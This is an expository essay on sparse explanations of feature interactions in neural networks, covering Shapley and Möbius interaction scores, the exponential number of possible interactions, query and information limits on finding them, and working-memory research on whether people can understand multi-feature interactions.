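# Sparse Explanations of Feature Interactions in Neural Networks, and Whether People Can Understand Them

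## What is a feature interaction, and what is a sparse explanation?

A feature interaction is a joint effect that several inputs have on a model's output, beyond the sum of their separate effects. The words "not" and "good" in a film review are a standard example, because "good" alone raises a sentiment score but "not good" lowers it. The survey *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) defines an interaction as any non-additive effect of several features on an outcome. The idea is much older than neural networks. In the 1840s, researchers at the Rothamsted agricultural station in England ran experiments that varied several factors at once, and in 1926 the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that only such experiments could reveal interactions.

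Interactions between features give neural networks much of their accuracy, but they also make the networks hard to explain, because a network with twenty inputs may respond to any combination of them. A sparse explanation is a short list of features and groups of features, each with a weight. A reader should be able to use the list to predict, fairly accurately, what the network would have produced with some of its inputs missing. The most widely used tools, SHAP and LIME, give a simpler kind of explanation called marginal attribution, which scores each feature but not groups of features.

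### Masks, baselines and the value function

*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) uses the example review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". A BERT language model fine-tuned to rate sentiment scored it +0.98, where positive numbers mean a favourable review. With "never" masked, the score fell to −0.96.

Each of the six words here is a feature, meaning one unit of the input that the experimenter can keep or remove. The experimenter also chooses what counts as a unit. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses words for some tasks and whole sentences or image patches for others. This choice affects which interactions can be found. Anyone who treats "never fails" as a single feature will get one score for the phrase and find no interaction between the two words.

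A mask is a choice of which features to keep. A six-word sentence has 2⁶ = 64 possible masks, from keeping every word to keeping none. Most models cannot accept an input with missing features, so a neutral value, called the baseline, replaces each feature the mask removes. For text, the baseline is usually a placeholder token. For images, *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) describes dividing a network's internal map of the picture into 25 blocks, using the ten most active as features, and replacing masked blocks with a fixed vector. For tables of data, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues replace masked values with values from other rows and average the results.

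The value function, v(S), is the model's numerical output when only the features in the set S are kept. In the example, v(all six words) = +0.98 and v(all but "never") = −0.96. (Notation varies between papers, and *SPEX* first uses S for the words that the mask removes.) A sentiment classifier outputs a number, but a chatbot outputs text, which researchers must first convert to a number. They commonly use the probability the model assigns to its original answer, or its original next word, after part of the prompt is removed. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that give each feature one score, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider the value function often the most consequential modelling choice in SHAP-type explanations, and the source of much of the disagreement between them.

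### One pair, worked through

The drop from +0.98 to −0.96 does not prove an interaction, because a model that simply treated "never" as a very positive word would show the same drop. To tell these two cases apart, we have to see what each word does without the other, which takes four measurements. The following numbers are invented for illustration and cover only the words "never" and "fails".

| Words kept (S) | v(S) |
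|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| "never" | −0.4 |
| "fails" | −0.6 |
| both | +0.5 |

If the effects simply added up, the two words together would score −1.0. They score +0.5, and the gap of 1.5 is the interaction. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, write the calculation for any two features i and j as

interaction(i, j) = v(i and j) − v(i) − v(j) + v(none),

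which here gives 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0 = 1.5. The result is zero whenever adding j changes the output by the same amount with i present as with i absent, which is just what it means for two features not to interact. In a longer input one can compute the same difference with any selection of the other words kept, and it need not come out the same each time. Interaction indices are rules for averaging over those contexts.

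The number also depends on the baseline, even when the model and the prediction stay the same. Sarpong and Commey use the function x₁·x₂, evaluated where both inputs equal 1, to show how one-score methods shift with the baseline, and the same example works for interactions. With a baseline of (0, 0), the formula gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. With a baseline of (1, 0), masking the first input changes nothing, because its replacement is also 1, and the formula gives 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0.

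### What one score per feature leaves out

SHAP rests on the Shapley value, which Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, traces to Lloyd Shapley's work of 1953 on games with several players. The original problem was how to value each player's prospects in a game where players can join forces. In the machine-learning version the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. One adds the features one at a time in a random order, notes how much the output changes when feature i arrives, and averages over all orders. For n features,

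φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and the fraction is the chance that exactly the members of S arrive before i. Shapley proved that no other rule meets four conditions at once: the scores add up to the total change in output, interchangeable features score equally, a feature that never changes anything scores zero, and the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores.

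Two words can be added in only two orders. "Never" changes the score by −0.4 when it comes first and by 0.5 − (−0.6) = 1.1 when it follows "fails", an average of 0.35. "Fails" changes the score by −0.6 when it comes first and by 0.9 when it follows "never", an average of 0.15. The two values add up to 0.5, as they should, and both are positive, although each word alone makes the review sound worse. This happens because the Shapley value divides every interaction equally among its members, as the appendix to *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes. Each word's value is its own effect plus half of the interaction of 1.5, which gives −0.4 + 0.75 = 0.35 for "never" and −0.6 + 0.75 = 0.15 for "fails".

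In a second invented model, "never" adds 0.35 to the output wherever it appears, "fails" adds 0.15, and the two words don't interact. Its Shapley values are also 0.35 and 0.15. But with "fails" masked, the second model returns +0.35 and the first returns −0.4. Someone who has only the two scores cannot tell which model produced them, or even whether masking a word will raise or lower the output. A similar problem arises with the real sentence, where Kang and colleagues report in *SPEX* that marginal methods credit both "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment.

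Features with similar SHAP values can act in different ways, and not only in examples chosen to show it. In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) studied random forests (large collections of decision trees) trained on four tables of data, and labelled each feature in each prediction as acting on its own, amplified by the others, made redundant by them, switched off or reversed. Among pairs of features with SHAP values of the same sign and within 10% of each other, 45–57% had different labels. Oh kept only the 812 of 3,360 cases with a relevant effect and a stable label, and a random forest is not a neural network, but the rate is far too high to come from a few odd cases.

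The interaction number can also mislead on its own. Oh gives two opposite situations in which it equals −0.25. In one, either of two features can trigger the output and both are present, so the second is redundant. In the other, the output needs both features and one condition is unmet, so the first feature has no effect. Readers can tell the two situations apart only by looking at the single-feature effects alongside the interaction.

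### Order, sparsity and faithfulness

The order of an interaction is the number of features in it. A single word's own effect has order one, and "never fails" has order two. Higher orders also occur. In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe a trolley problem rewritten so that one answer was clearly right. GPT-4o mini still got it right only 8% of the time. SHAP attributed the failures to individual occurrences of the word "trolley", but replacing the word with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. Their method found an interaction of order four, between two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". When they replaced all four with synonyms, the failure rate dropped to near zero. This is decent evidence that the group matters, but replacing four words is also a bigger change than replacing one, and their account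 doesn't mention a control in which four other words were replaced.

An explanation that includes interactions is a sum of terms. The simplest kind is the AND term, which adds its weight only when every feature in its group is kept. The toy pair has three AND terms, with weights of −0.4 for "never", −0.6 for "fails" and +1.5 for the two together. The weights of AND terms are called Möbius coefficients. Other kinds of term give different weights for the same model.

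An explanation is sparse if few of its terms differ noticeably from zero, and low-order if none of its terms involves many features. Neither property implies the other. Suppose a model has twenty inputs and raises an alarm only when all twenty are present. One AND term describes it completely, so the explanation is as sparse as possible, but that term involves all twenty inputs and so has order twenty. If instead every pair of the twenty inputs has its own weight, no term has order above two, but there are 190 pairs, so the explanation is low-order without being sparse.

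In the literature, "sparse" can mean that an explanation uses a small fraction of the possible terms, or that it is short enough for a person to read easily. A list of 190 terms is sparse in the first sense, because twenty features can form 1,048,576 groups, but it is a long list to read. Calling an explanation sparse therefore means little without giving the number and kind of terms. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang and colleagues call their models sparse because a few thousand AND terms, out of about a million, reproduce them almost perfectly. That helps an algorithm a great deal, but it may not help a reader.

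The difference between low order and sparsity also matters for computation. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, study networks built as a sum of components that each use only some of the features. They look for the smallest set of features that, when held fixed, guarantees the prediction however the other features vary within a set range. They prove that, under standard assumptions about computational complexity, this search takes exponentially many checks in the worst case, each of them hard in itself, even when interactions are low-order, meaning that no component uses more than a fixed number of features. The search becomes manageable when the pattern of interactions is sparse and the components have limited overlap. Sparsity here describes how the components connect, so the theorem does not guarantee a short list of terms.

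A short list is worth having only if it matches the model. The usual test is faithfulness, written R²: the share of the variation in the model's output, across masks, that the explanation reproduces. If v̂(S) is the explanation's prediction for a mask and v̄ the model's average output over all masks,

R² = 1 − Σ (v(S) − v̂(S))² / Σ (v(S) − v̄)².

A value of 1 means the explanation predicts every masked output exactly, 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means it does worse. Long inputs have too many possible masks to run them all, so researchers test on a sample. *SPEX* uses 10,000 random masks for each input.

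In the toy pair, adding up the Shapley values of the kept words gives the right answer for no words and for both words, but is off by 0.75 for each single word, which gives an R² of −0.59. R² is this low partly because the Shapley value fixes the constant at v(none). If the constant can also vary, the best explanation with one score per word reaches an R² of about 0.2. Adding the pair term raises it to 1. High faithfulness on masked inputs applies only to those inputs, and some of them are unlike anything in the model's training data.

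### Model or data, one prediction or all of them

Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) stress in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* that "interaction" refers to how features behave inside a predictive model, not to whether they tend to occur together. A person's height and weight are correlated, but they don't interact in a model that adds a separate score for each. In the function 3·x₁·x₂, the two inputs interact even if they are statistically independent.

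A second distinction is between interactions in the process that produced the data and interactions in the model trained on it. Older statistical work was mostly about the first kind. Oh tested both, using artificial data from known formulas. For a purely additive formula, the scores for pairs of features were exactly zero when computed on the formula itself. Models trained on noisy samples from it had small spurious interactions, at most 0.07 of the output's standard deviation and smaller still for the neural network. An accurate explanation of a model should report these interactions because the model does contain them, but a scientist would be mistaken to read them as a finding about the world.

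Explanations also differ in scope: a local explanation covers one prediction, as with the review sentence, and a global one covers the model's behaviour over a whole data set. The same mathematics works for global explanations, with a different value function. The method SAGE, for example, replaces the output for one input with the model's average error over many, as Sarpong and Commey explain. Local and global explanations can differ a good deal. In Oh's model of medical insurance charges, the part of smoking's effect that depends on the patient's other features changes sign at a body-mass index of 30, so an average over all patients would partly cancel it out. The explanations of language models described so far are local, so "never" and "fails" may have a quite different effect in another review.

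Four measurements are enough to determine the interaction between two words. For an input of realistic length, we need to know how many interactions are possible, how to find the few that matter without testing each one, and whether a person who reads the resulting list can predict what the model will do.

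## Why does the number of possible interactions grow exponentially?

Each of n features can be either in a group or out of it, so there are 2ⁿ possible groups. Every extra feature doubles this number, because each existing group can appear with or without the new feature. Excluding the empty group gives 2ⁿ − 1, so the six words of "Her acting never fails to impress" form 63 groups. Six of these are single words, which leaves 57 possible interactions.

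The number of groups with exactly k members is n! / (k! (n − k)!), which gives the following counts. The last two columns include single features.

| Features | Pairs | Groups of three | Groups of up to five | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 637 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 21,699 | 1,048,575 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 79,375,495 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 | about 8.3 × 10¹² | about 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ |

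A thousand features is not an extreme case. It is about two pages of text with each word as a feature.

Physicists face the same count. In a system of N parts, each part is either in an interaction or not, so a theory with no restrictions has about 2ᴺ interaction strengths to measure. Roberts (2021), in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, points out that measuring them all would take about as many experiments as anyone could ever perform on the system. The theory would be a look-up table of past results, with no power to predict new ones. Roberts argues that physics avoids this problem because only a few parts interact at a time, and mostly only neighbours. (He calls the limit on group size "sparsity", although it is a limit on order.) The restriction to neighbours helps less with text. For example, some of the questions that researchers use to test interaction methods need facts from several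 Wikipedia articles.

### Storing, querying and reading

The number of possible interactions makes them hard to store, query and read, and each problem becomes serious at a different size. At eight bytes per number, the full list of Möbius coefficients takes about 8 megabytes for 20 features and nearly 9 terabytes for 40. Queries, meaning runs of the model on masked inputs, usually become a problem before storage does. At 100 queries per second, running every mask takes about three hours for 20 features and almost 350 years for 40. Reading becomes impractical even sooner, since a person spending one second on each pair would need well over an hour for the 4,950 pairs among 100 features.

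A short list of coefficients is easy to store and may be easy to read, depending on how much a person can hold in mind, but finding those coefficients may still take many queries. The alarm that sounds only when all twenty inputs are present needs a single coefficient, but someone who doesn't know which one still has to find it among about a million.

### An arbitrary model needs every mask

As Kang and colleagues note in *Learning to Understand*, nobody can compute the Möbius coefficients of an arbitrary value function with fewer than 2ⁿ queries. The proof is short. The coefficient of a group T is

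m(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) v(S),

where the sum runs over every set S inside T, including the empty set and T itself. For a pair, this is the four-measurement formula for "never" and "fails".

Suppose an analyst has run the model on every mask except the one that keeps the set U. The other outputs don't constrain v(U), because an arbitrary function can take any value at any mask. Changing v(U) by some amount δ leaves all the collected outputs the same. But v(U) appears in the formula for every group that contains U, so the change shifts 2^(n − |U|) coefficients by δ, up or down. Two models with different interactions therefore fit the same data. Choosing each mask based on earlier outputs doesn't help, since those outputs are the same for both models.

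If we skipped the run in the toy pair that keeps only "never", we couldn't work out the interaction from the other three runs. It would be 1.5 if the skipped run's output were −0.4, but 0.75 if the output were +0.35.

Counting the possible models leads to the same conclusion. Even if the output can only be yes or no, there are 2^(2ⁿ) ways to assign an output to every mask. For black-and-white images of nine pixels, the example Roberts uses, that is about 10¹⁵⁴, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the possibilities, so identifying the model takes 2ⁿ answers.

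The argument applies to Shapley values too, so it is puzzling that SHAP works at all. Part of the reason is that SHAP only approximates them, and an average over many masks barely changes when one typical output changes. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) gives a fast method with a guarantee on the overall error, and also shows why we should not expect every score to be right to within a constant factor. Suppose v is zero everywhere except possibly at one hidden set. The scores are all zero exactly when no such set exists, and with a black-box model the only way to find out is to try all the masks. Kang and colleagues give a different reason for SHAP's success, which is that the functions people care about are not arbitrary. Methods for finding interactions depend on this much more than SHAP does.

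### What random masks reveal

The simplest way to sample masks is to toss a fair coin for each feature. Such a mask keeps all k features in a given group with probability ½ × ½ × … × ½ = 2⁻ᵏ, which is also the share of masks in which an AND term on those features affects the output. Out of 10,000 random masks, about 2,500 keep both features in a given pair, about 310 keep all of a given group of five, and about ten keep all of a given group of ten.

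The chance that any of the 10,000 masks triggers the twenty-input alarm is only about 1%. If none does, an explanation that always predicts "no alarm" will match every sampled output but be wrong about the one input that someone wanted explained. High-order AND terms are hard to find by random sampling, and leaving them out barely lowers an explanation's score in a test on random masks.

Keeping more than half the features makes large groups easier to detect, but harder to distinguish from their own subgroups. *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (Erginbas, Kang et al., 2026) compares two AND terms, one on d features and one on d − 1 of them. If a mask keeps each feature with probability p, it separates the two terms only when it keeps the smaller group and drops the extra feature, which has probability p^(d−1)(1 − p). When p is close to 1, the two terms nearly always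 switch on and off together. The usual guarantees in compressed sensing, which recovers sparse signals from random measurements, require this overlap to be small, and the paper calculates that this means a p of roughly 0.16. At that rate, about one mask in 1,800 separates the terms for d = 5, and one in 17 million for d = 10. This rules out one kind of guarantee, but other methods may still work well with random masks in practice. The paper gives this as a reason to choose each mask based on earlier results.

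### Limiting the order

One remedy is to ignore large groups. If no interaction involves more than d features, the outputs for masks that keep at most d features determine the outputs for all other masks. With 20 features and a limit of five, this reduces the number of queries from 1,048,576 to 21,700. For large n, there are about nᵈ/d! groups of at most d features, so the number of groups grows polynomially with n instead of exponentially, as 2ⁿ does.

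A polynomial can still be very large. With 100 features and the same limit of five, there are more than 79 million coefficients to determine, and without further assumptions each one requires a query. In *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues say that methods that list every group are practical only up to around 20 features. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compare the roughly 20,000 queries that SPEX needs in the 100-feature case with 100⁵, or ten billion, possible interactions. That figure counts the same group many times in different orders. The true number is about 126 times smaller, but still far larger than 20,000.

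Estimating the interactions from a sample doesn't avoid the problem either. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) analysed an estimator that uses every masked output to estimate every group's score. For single features, its variance grows no faster than log n, where n is the number of features. For Shapley-type scores of groups of k features, it can grow like nᵏ⁻¹. With 100 features, moving from pairs to triples can therefore take about a hundred times as many queries for the same accuracy. When they used this estimator to correct the errors of a simpler fitted model on 32 tabular data sets, it improved the scores for single features, and for pairs unless there were many features. For larger groups, it sometimes made the scores worse, even with many queries.

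Refaeli and colleagues proved that finding the smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction is hard even when interactions are low-order. The same search takes only a linear number of checks in an additive network with no interactions.

Some researchers reduce n instead. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), which tracks interactions in language models during supervised fine-tuning, argues that a small set of important input variables is often enough to estimate the overall strength of interactions. Ten variables have only 1,024 masks. However, the analysis cannot show any interaction involving an omitted variable, and a variable that matters only in combination with others is easy to omit by mistake.

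### Few terms among many candidates

If only a few terms matter, the task changes from measuring every coefficient to identifying the few that aren't close to zero. There are 166,667,500 groups of up to three among 1,000 features. Give each a number, and 28 binary digits are enough to name any one of them, because 2²⁸ is about 268 million. A group of up to five takes 43. In general the number of bits is about

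log₂(nᵈ/d!) = d log₂ n − log₂ d!,

so for a fixed order it grows only with the logarithm of n. Doubling the input to 2,000 features multiplies the number of triples by about eight but adds only three bits to each name. A list of ten interactions among 1,000 features takes at most 280 bits plus the weights, while the full table has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries.

A short description doesn't show that anyone can find it cheaply, but it does set a minimum. Erginbas and colleagues consider models with s AND terms of order at most d, whose weights are whole numbers from 1 to s. Specifying such a model takes at least s·d·log₂(n/d) bits. Each query returns a whole number between 0 and s², which carries at most 2 log₂ s + 1 bits, so the number of queries must be at least

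s·d·log₂(n/d) / (2 log₂ s + 1).

For 100 terms of order up to three among 1,000 features, the minimum is 176. They also give an algorithm that stays within a factor of about log s of this minimum, ignoring constants. The algorithm assumes that the outputs are exact and that the weights of different terms never cancel. Real networks meet the first condition only roughly, because their small coefficients are rarely exactly zero.

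In practice, recovery takes more queries, but still far fewer than 2ⁿ. In a simulation with 1,000 features and 100 randomly placed interactions, Kang and colleagues recovered every term with about 100,000 queries. Butler and colleagues tested *ProxySPEX* with between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n masks, which is 4,096 to 16,384 for a 256-word review. They chose this scale because they assumed that the number of important terms grows in proportion to n, and they call it a heuristic because the theory behind it doesn't strictly apply.

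### How much a query can tell us

Real outputs also contain noise, or variation that the explanation has no terms for, so each query carries less information than the counting argument allows. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, treat masking as communication over a noisy line. The message is the list of features that matter, and each masked output gives partial, noisy information about it. If k of n features matter and all sets of k features are equally likely, the message contains log₂(n! / (k! (n − k)!)) bits. Dividing by the number of queries gives the rate, in bits per query. The capacity is the most information a query can supply on average, with the best choice of masks.

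Their main theorem is that when the rate exceeds the capacity, the probability of getting the list wrong approaches 1 as the problem grows, for any method and any amount of computing. They also argue that below capacity, a decoder that tries every possible list will succeed, given enough queries. Sparse explanations take far fewer bits to describe. Naming ten important features out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, while scoring all 1,000 on a 16-step scale takes 4,000.

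To compare this limit with ordinary methods, they simulated models with 12 features, of which two mattered, and added a little noise. The best decoder could try all 66 possible pairs. It abruptly began to succeed at about the number of queries where the estimated information passed the 6 bits in the message. LASSO, the type of regression behind LIME, which pushes most weights to zero, needed more queries. Ordinary least squares, which stands in for KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate SHAP values, needed the most. So for some numbers of queries, the data contain the answer but the standard methods often miss it. Trying every combination is impractical on real inputs, since there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten important features out of 1,000.

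The threshold is best read as a minimum, because Karakaya and Ercetin count all the information the outputs give about the weights, including their sizes, and only part of it helps identify which features matter. Their image experiment is also weaker evidence than it looks. With 300 queries, a regression located a face in a photograph divided into well under 150 regions, but failed as the number of regions approached 300. The "model" was only the brightness of the face plus noise, and a regression would be expected to do poorly anyway with about as many unknowns as measurements.

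In another experiment, Karakaya and Ercetin removed the noise, added pairwise terms to the outputs, and used both regressions to identify the important single features. As the pairwise terms grew stronger, neither regression could reach an error rate of zero. Leaving out interactions therefore makes an explanation with one score per feature less accurate, even when it is used only to identify the important features.

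Adding groups to the list of candidates turns that interference back into signal but makes the message longer. The increase is modest at low orders, where naming a group of up to three features takes 28 bits, compared with 10 for a single feature. At high orders, the problem is the number of queries needed. Suppose a noiseless model has exactly one AND term, of known order and weight, so that each query reveals only whether the mask kept the whole group. If a coin toss decides whether a mask keeps each feature, an answer carries at most 0.54 bits on average for a triple and 0.011 bits for a group of ten. Finding the group among 1,000 features then takes at least 51 queries for a triple and about 7,000 for a group of ten. Masks that keep 93% of the features would lower the second figure to 78, because the group of ten would then survive about half the time. But when many terms overlap, such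 masks make it hard to tell a group from its subgroups.

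## Why would an explanation have to be sparse to be understood?

A short list of interactions takes few bits to describe, but people don't read in bits, and they might manage a long list just as well. Many researchers nonetheless take it for granted that only short explanations can be understood. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. To understand an explanation, a person must hold its parts in mind together.
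2. People can hold only a few parts in mind at once.
3. A dense explanation has more parts than that.
4. So people can understand only sparse explanations.

Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) make this argument about tables of data in *Overlooked and Underutilized*. They write that someone faced with a row of 500 columns has to read them one by one and soon passes a working-memory limit of seven items, plus or minus two. They propose grouping related columns into units that a reader can recognise at a glance.

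The word "parts" here can mean either the terms in a list or the features that interact within one term, and the evidence about the two is quite different.

### Predicting without an overview

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton called a model simulatable if a person can contemplate all of it at once. He also described this as a person being able to step through every calculation in a reasonable time, given the input and the model's parameters. Researchers now often measure simulatability by how well a person given the explanation can predict the model's output.

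A person can work through a calculation without holding all of it in mind at once. For example, an explanation might have a weight for each of the 190 pairs among twenty features. If a mask keeps ten features, 45 of the weights apply, and a person can add them up on paper while remembering only the running total and the next number. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, argue more generally that the mental load of a task depends on its most complex step, and that adding more steps needn't increase it, as when someone counts the peas in a box.

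Someone can add up 45 weights and still not know which word would reverse the output, or whether two features cancel each other out, because that requires seeing how the terms relate to one another. So the first premise is plausible if understanding means being able to predict what the model will do, but false if it only means being able to calculate one output at a time.

### How many things can a person hold?

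The usual source for the second premise is the psychologist George Miller (1956), who concluded that immediate memory holds a limited number of items, almost regardless of how much information each one carries. He had expected the limit to be on the total amount of information. People can repeat about seven decimal digits, which carry 3.3 bits each, or 23 bits in all. If 23 bits were the limit, they could repeat only two or three words drawn at random from a set of 1,000, at about 10 bits per word. In an experiment by Hayes, they repeated about five such words, and about nine binary digits. Miller called the items chunks, meaning whatever a person handles as one unit, so the letters FBICIAUSA are nine chunks to some people and three to anyone who knows the abbreviations.

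The effort needed to find an interaction is different from the effort needed to remember it. A group of three features takes more bits to name than a single feature. But three words that form a familiar phrase may take up no more room in a reader's memory than one word, while three unrelated columns of a table take up three places.

Miller's seven was a rough estimate. Nelson Cowan's review *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) put the limit at three to five chunks. His *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect* (2015) puts it at about three for adults who must attend to all the items at once. It also reprints emails in which Miller praised the revision and recalled knowing in 1954 that one kind of memory test gave a limit of only about four. If Cowan is right, the limit that Karolczak and Stefanowski use is too high.

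Researchers still disagree about the capacity of working memory. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, gave the same people two tests that rival research groups use. In one they had to remember the colours of squares shown for about an eighth of a second, and in the other they had to respond to every relevant feature of a figure. The scores were correlated, but the figure test gave a capacity about one unit higher. Morra and colleagues suggest that people doing the squares test use one unit for the procedure, which the usual count leaves out. Readers of an explanation also have to remember a procedure, such as adding a weight only when every feature in its group is present.

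People also forget how items go together before they forget the items themselves. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, had participants memorise word lists and then tested them on one word. They made more mistakes with longer lists, but their wrong answers were nearly always other words from the same list. If the same holds for explanations, which Oberauer didn't test, a reader of a long list might remember the features and the weights but attach the wrong weight to a group of features.

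In most of these experiments, participants can't see the material during the test, but a reader can look back at an explanation. Memory span therefore doesn't limit how long an explanation can be, although it may limit how many parts a reader can relate to each other at once. Taken literally, a limit of four parts would also rule out a SHAP chart with ten scores and even a list of ten interactions, which most researchers would call very sparse.

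### Reading one interaction

Better evidence comes from an experiment on how the order of an interaction affects readers. Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, asked people to interpret statistical interactions shown as bar graphs. They chose this task because the effect of each variable in an interaction depends on the others, so people have to consider all of them together.

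The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all with experience of such data. Each problem showed graphs of invented data on an everyday topic, with an incomplete description that the participant had to complete correctly. One problem, for example, was about a preference for fresh cakes over frozen ones. In a two-way interaction, this preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. A third variable changes the size of that difference, and a fourth changes how much the third variable affects it. Every variable had only two values.

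A graph of a higher-order interaction also has more bars, and that alone could make it harder to understand. The researchers therefore compared one three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems that also had eight bars in total, and one four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems.

Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions. On five-way interactions, participants did no better than chance. According to the news report *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), they also became less confident as the problems became more complex, and after the harder ones some said things like "I kept losing information". The researchers concluded that a structure of four variables is at the limit of what people can process.

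An earlier survey points to a similar limit. Halford, Wilson and Phillips asked experienced academics and graduate students what was the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten said two-way, fourteen said three-way and six said four-way.

A later experiment suggests that performance declines gradually up to four-way interactions. Du and Sun (2022), in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, gave a similar task to 86 students who knew little about interactions. The students saw worked examples and practised with feedback, and the graphs and text stayed on the screen while they answered. Fifty of them solved both four-way problems, whereas about five would have done so by guessing among the four answer options. Sixty-three solved both of the problems that paired two three-way interactions, and they took about 52 seconds per problem, compared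 with 65 for the four-way ones. Four-way interactions are therefore hard, but many beginners can understand them after a little training. Du and Sun didn't test five-way interactions, so the finding that people perform at chance on those rests on the 30 people in the 2005 study.

It makes sense that interactions among more features are harder to understand, since each added feature doubles the number of outputs to compare, from four for a pair like "never" and "fails" to 32 for a five-way interaction.

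But these experiments tested whether people can work out an interaction from its outcomes, which is much harder than understanding one that someone has already put into words. "The alarm sounds only when all twenty inputs are present" describes an interaction of order twenty, and it is easy to understand because the inputs all play the same role, so the word "all" covers them. A high-order AND term can therefore be easy to read on its own, but overlapping terms are harder. Five features can form 31 groups, each with its own weight, and then the effect of any one feature can differ across all sixteen combinations of the other four.

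To tell such cases apart, Halford, Wilson and Phillips define the effective complexity of a relation as the smallest number of variables to which it can be reduced without losing information. Suppose John played tennis at the school and soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. This relation has three variables (person, game and place), but the game determines the place, so a reader can consider two at a time, first who played which game and then where each game was played. If Mark also played soccer at the school, recombining those pairs would wrongly imply that John played soccer there too, so the reader has to consider all three variables together. For explanations, this measure seems more useful than order because it counts how many variables the reader has to combine.

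### Noticing one relation among several

How many interactions people can take in is a separate question from how many features they can relate within one interaction. An experiment with very simple graphs suggests that the number of interactions may be small. In *Reading a graph is like reading a paragraph* (2024), Boger and Franconeri showed people a few bars for 15 seconds and asked them to look for interesting patterns. Four bars allow only six pairwise comparisons. Each graph contained something implausible, such as a burger with fries that had fewer calories than the burger alone.

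Viewers missed the odd comparison more often when its bars were far apart. In the restaurant graph, 54% missed it when the bars were far apart and 24% when they were close together. In a graph of phone batteries, the figures were 58% and 32%. In a smaller follow-up, 44% of viewers failed to notice that a child had shrunk between the ages of ten and twelve, but none missed it when the two heights were side by side. Boger and Franconeri think people may judge only one or a few such relations at a time.

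This supports the idea that an explanation should direct attention to a few relations, but it doesn't show that the rest must be left out, because both groups saw the same numbers. A better arrangement roughly halved the misses for the restaurant and phone graphs. The format may also matter. According to *Flexibility in data interpretation*, a study of how format affects the reading of data, graph readers may be able to take in the gap between two bars, or the bend of a line, as a single unit. Tables probably don't allow this, and interactions are usually listed in tables.

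### Can learning, searching or software raise the limit?

The most obvious objection is that people can learn larger chunks. Miller describes an experiment in which Sidney Smith taught people to recode binary digits, for instance by turning each group of three into one digit from 0 to 7. After five or ten minutes, they could repeat more binary digits than the usual nine, though fewer than Smith had hoped. Smith then drilled himself until he could repeat about 40.

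However, chunking makes the relations inside a chunk temporarily inaccessible, as Halford, Wilson and Phillips point out. A driver can treat speed as one number on a dial, but has to think about distance and time separately again to see how speed depends on them. Similarly, a reader who treats "never fails" as one unit has less to remember but can't see how the two words interact.

People also need to see the same elements together repeatedly before they form a chunk. An analyst who studies one model every day may come to recognise its common groups. But local explanations can contain different groups for every input, and someone who sees a single explanation of a refused loan has no chance to learn any. *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) calls the basic units of an explanation "cognitive chunks". It proposes studying, as separate factors,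 what the units are, how many there are, how they are organised and how they combine, but gives no maximum number.

A second objection is that nobody has to read a long list from top to bottom. Often the reader has a narrower question. Tim Miller, in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review of research in the social sciences, argues that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. For AND terms, such a question can shorten the list a great deal. Since the output for a set S is the sum of the weights of all groups inside S,

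v(S) − v(S without i) = Σ m(T),

where the sum runs only over groups T inside S that contain feature i. With both words of the toy pair kept, masking "never" removes its own weight of −0.4 and the pair's weight of +1.5, so the output falls by 1.1. In an explanation with twenty single features and all 190 pairs, a question about one feature involves 20 of the 210 terms.

Twenty terms are still a lot, and readers must know which question to ask. In *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective*, a reply to critics, Halford and his co-authors discuss this puzzle: if Friday comes five days after the day before yesterday, what day is tomorrow? The answer is Wednesday. The puzzle is easy when written as x + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6, where x is tomorrow and Sunday is day 1, because people who know some algebra have already learned the steps. Without the equation, they have to plan the steps themselves, which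 requires grasping the structure of the whole problem. Someone exploring a long list of interactions faces a similar difficulty, unless the designer has organised the list well.

Reading only the largest terms can also mislead. If one term has a weight of 1 and 190 others have weights of 0.01 each, the small ones together outweigh the large one.

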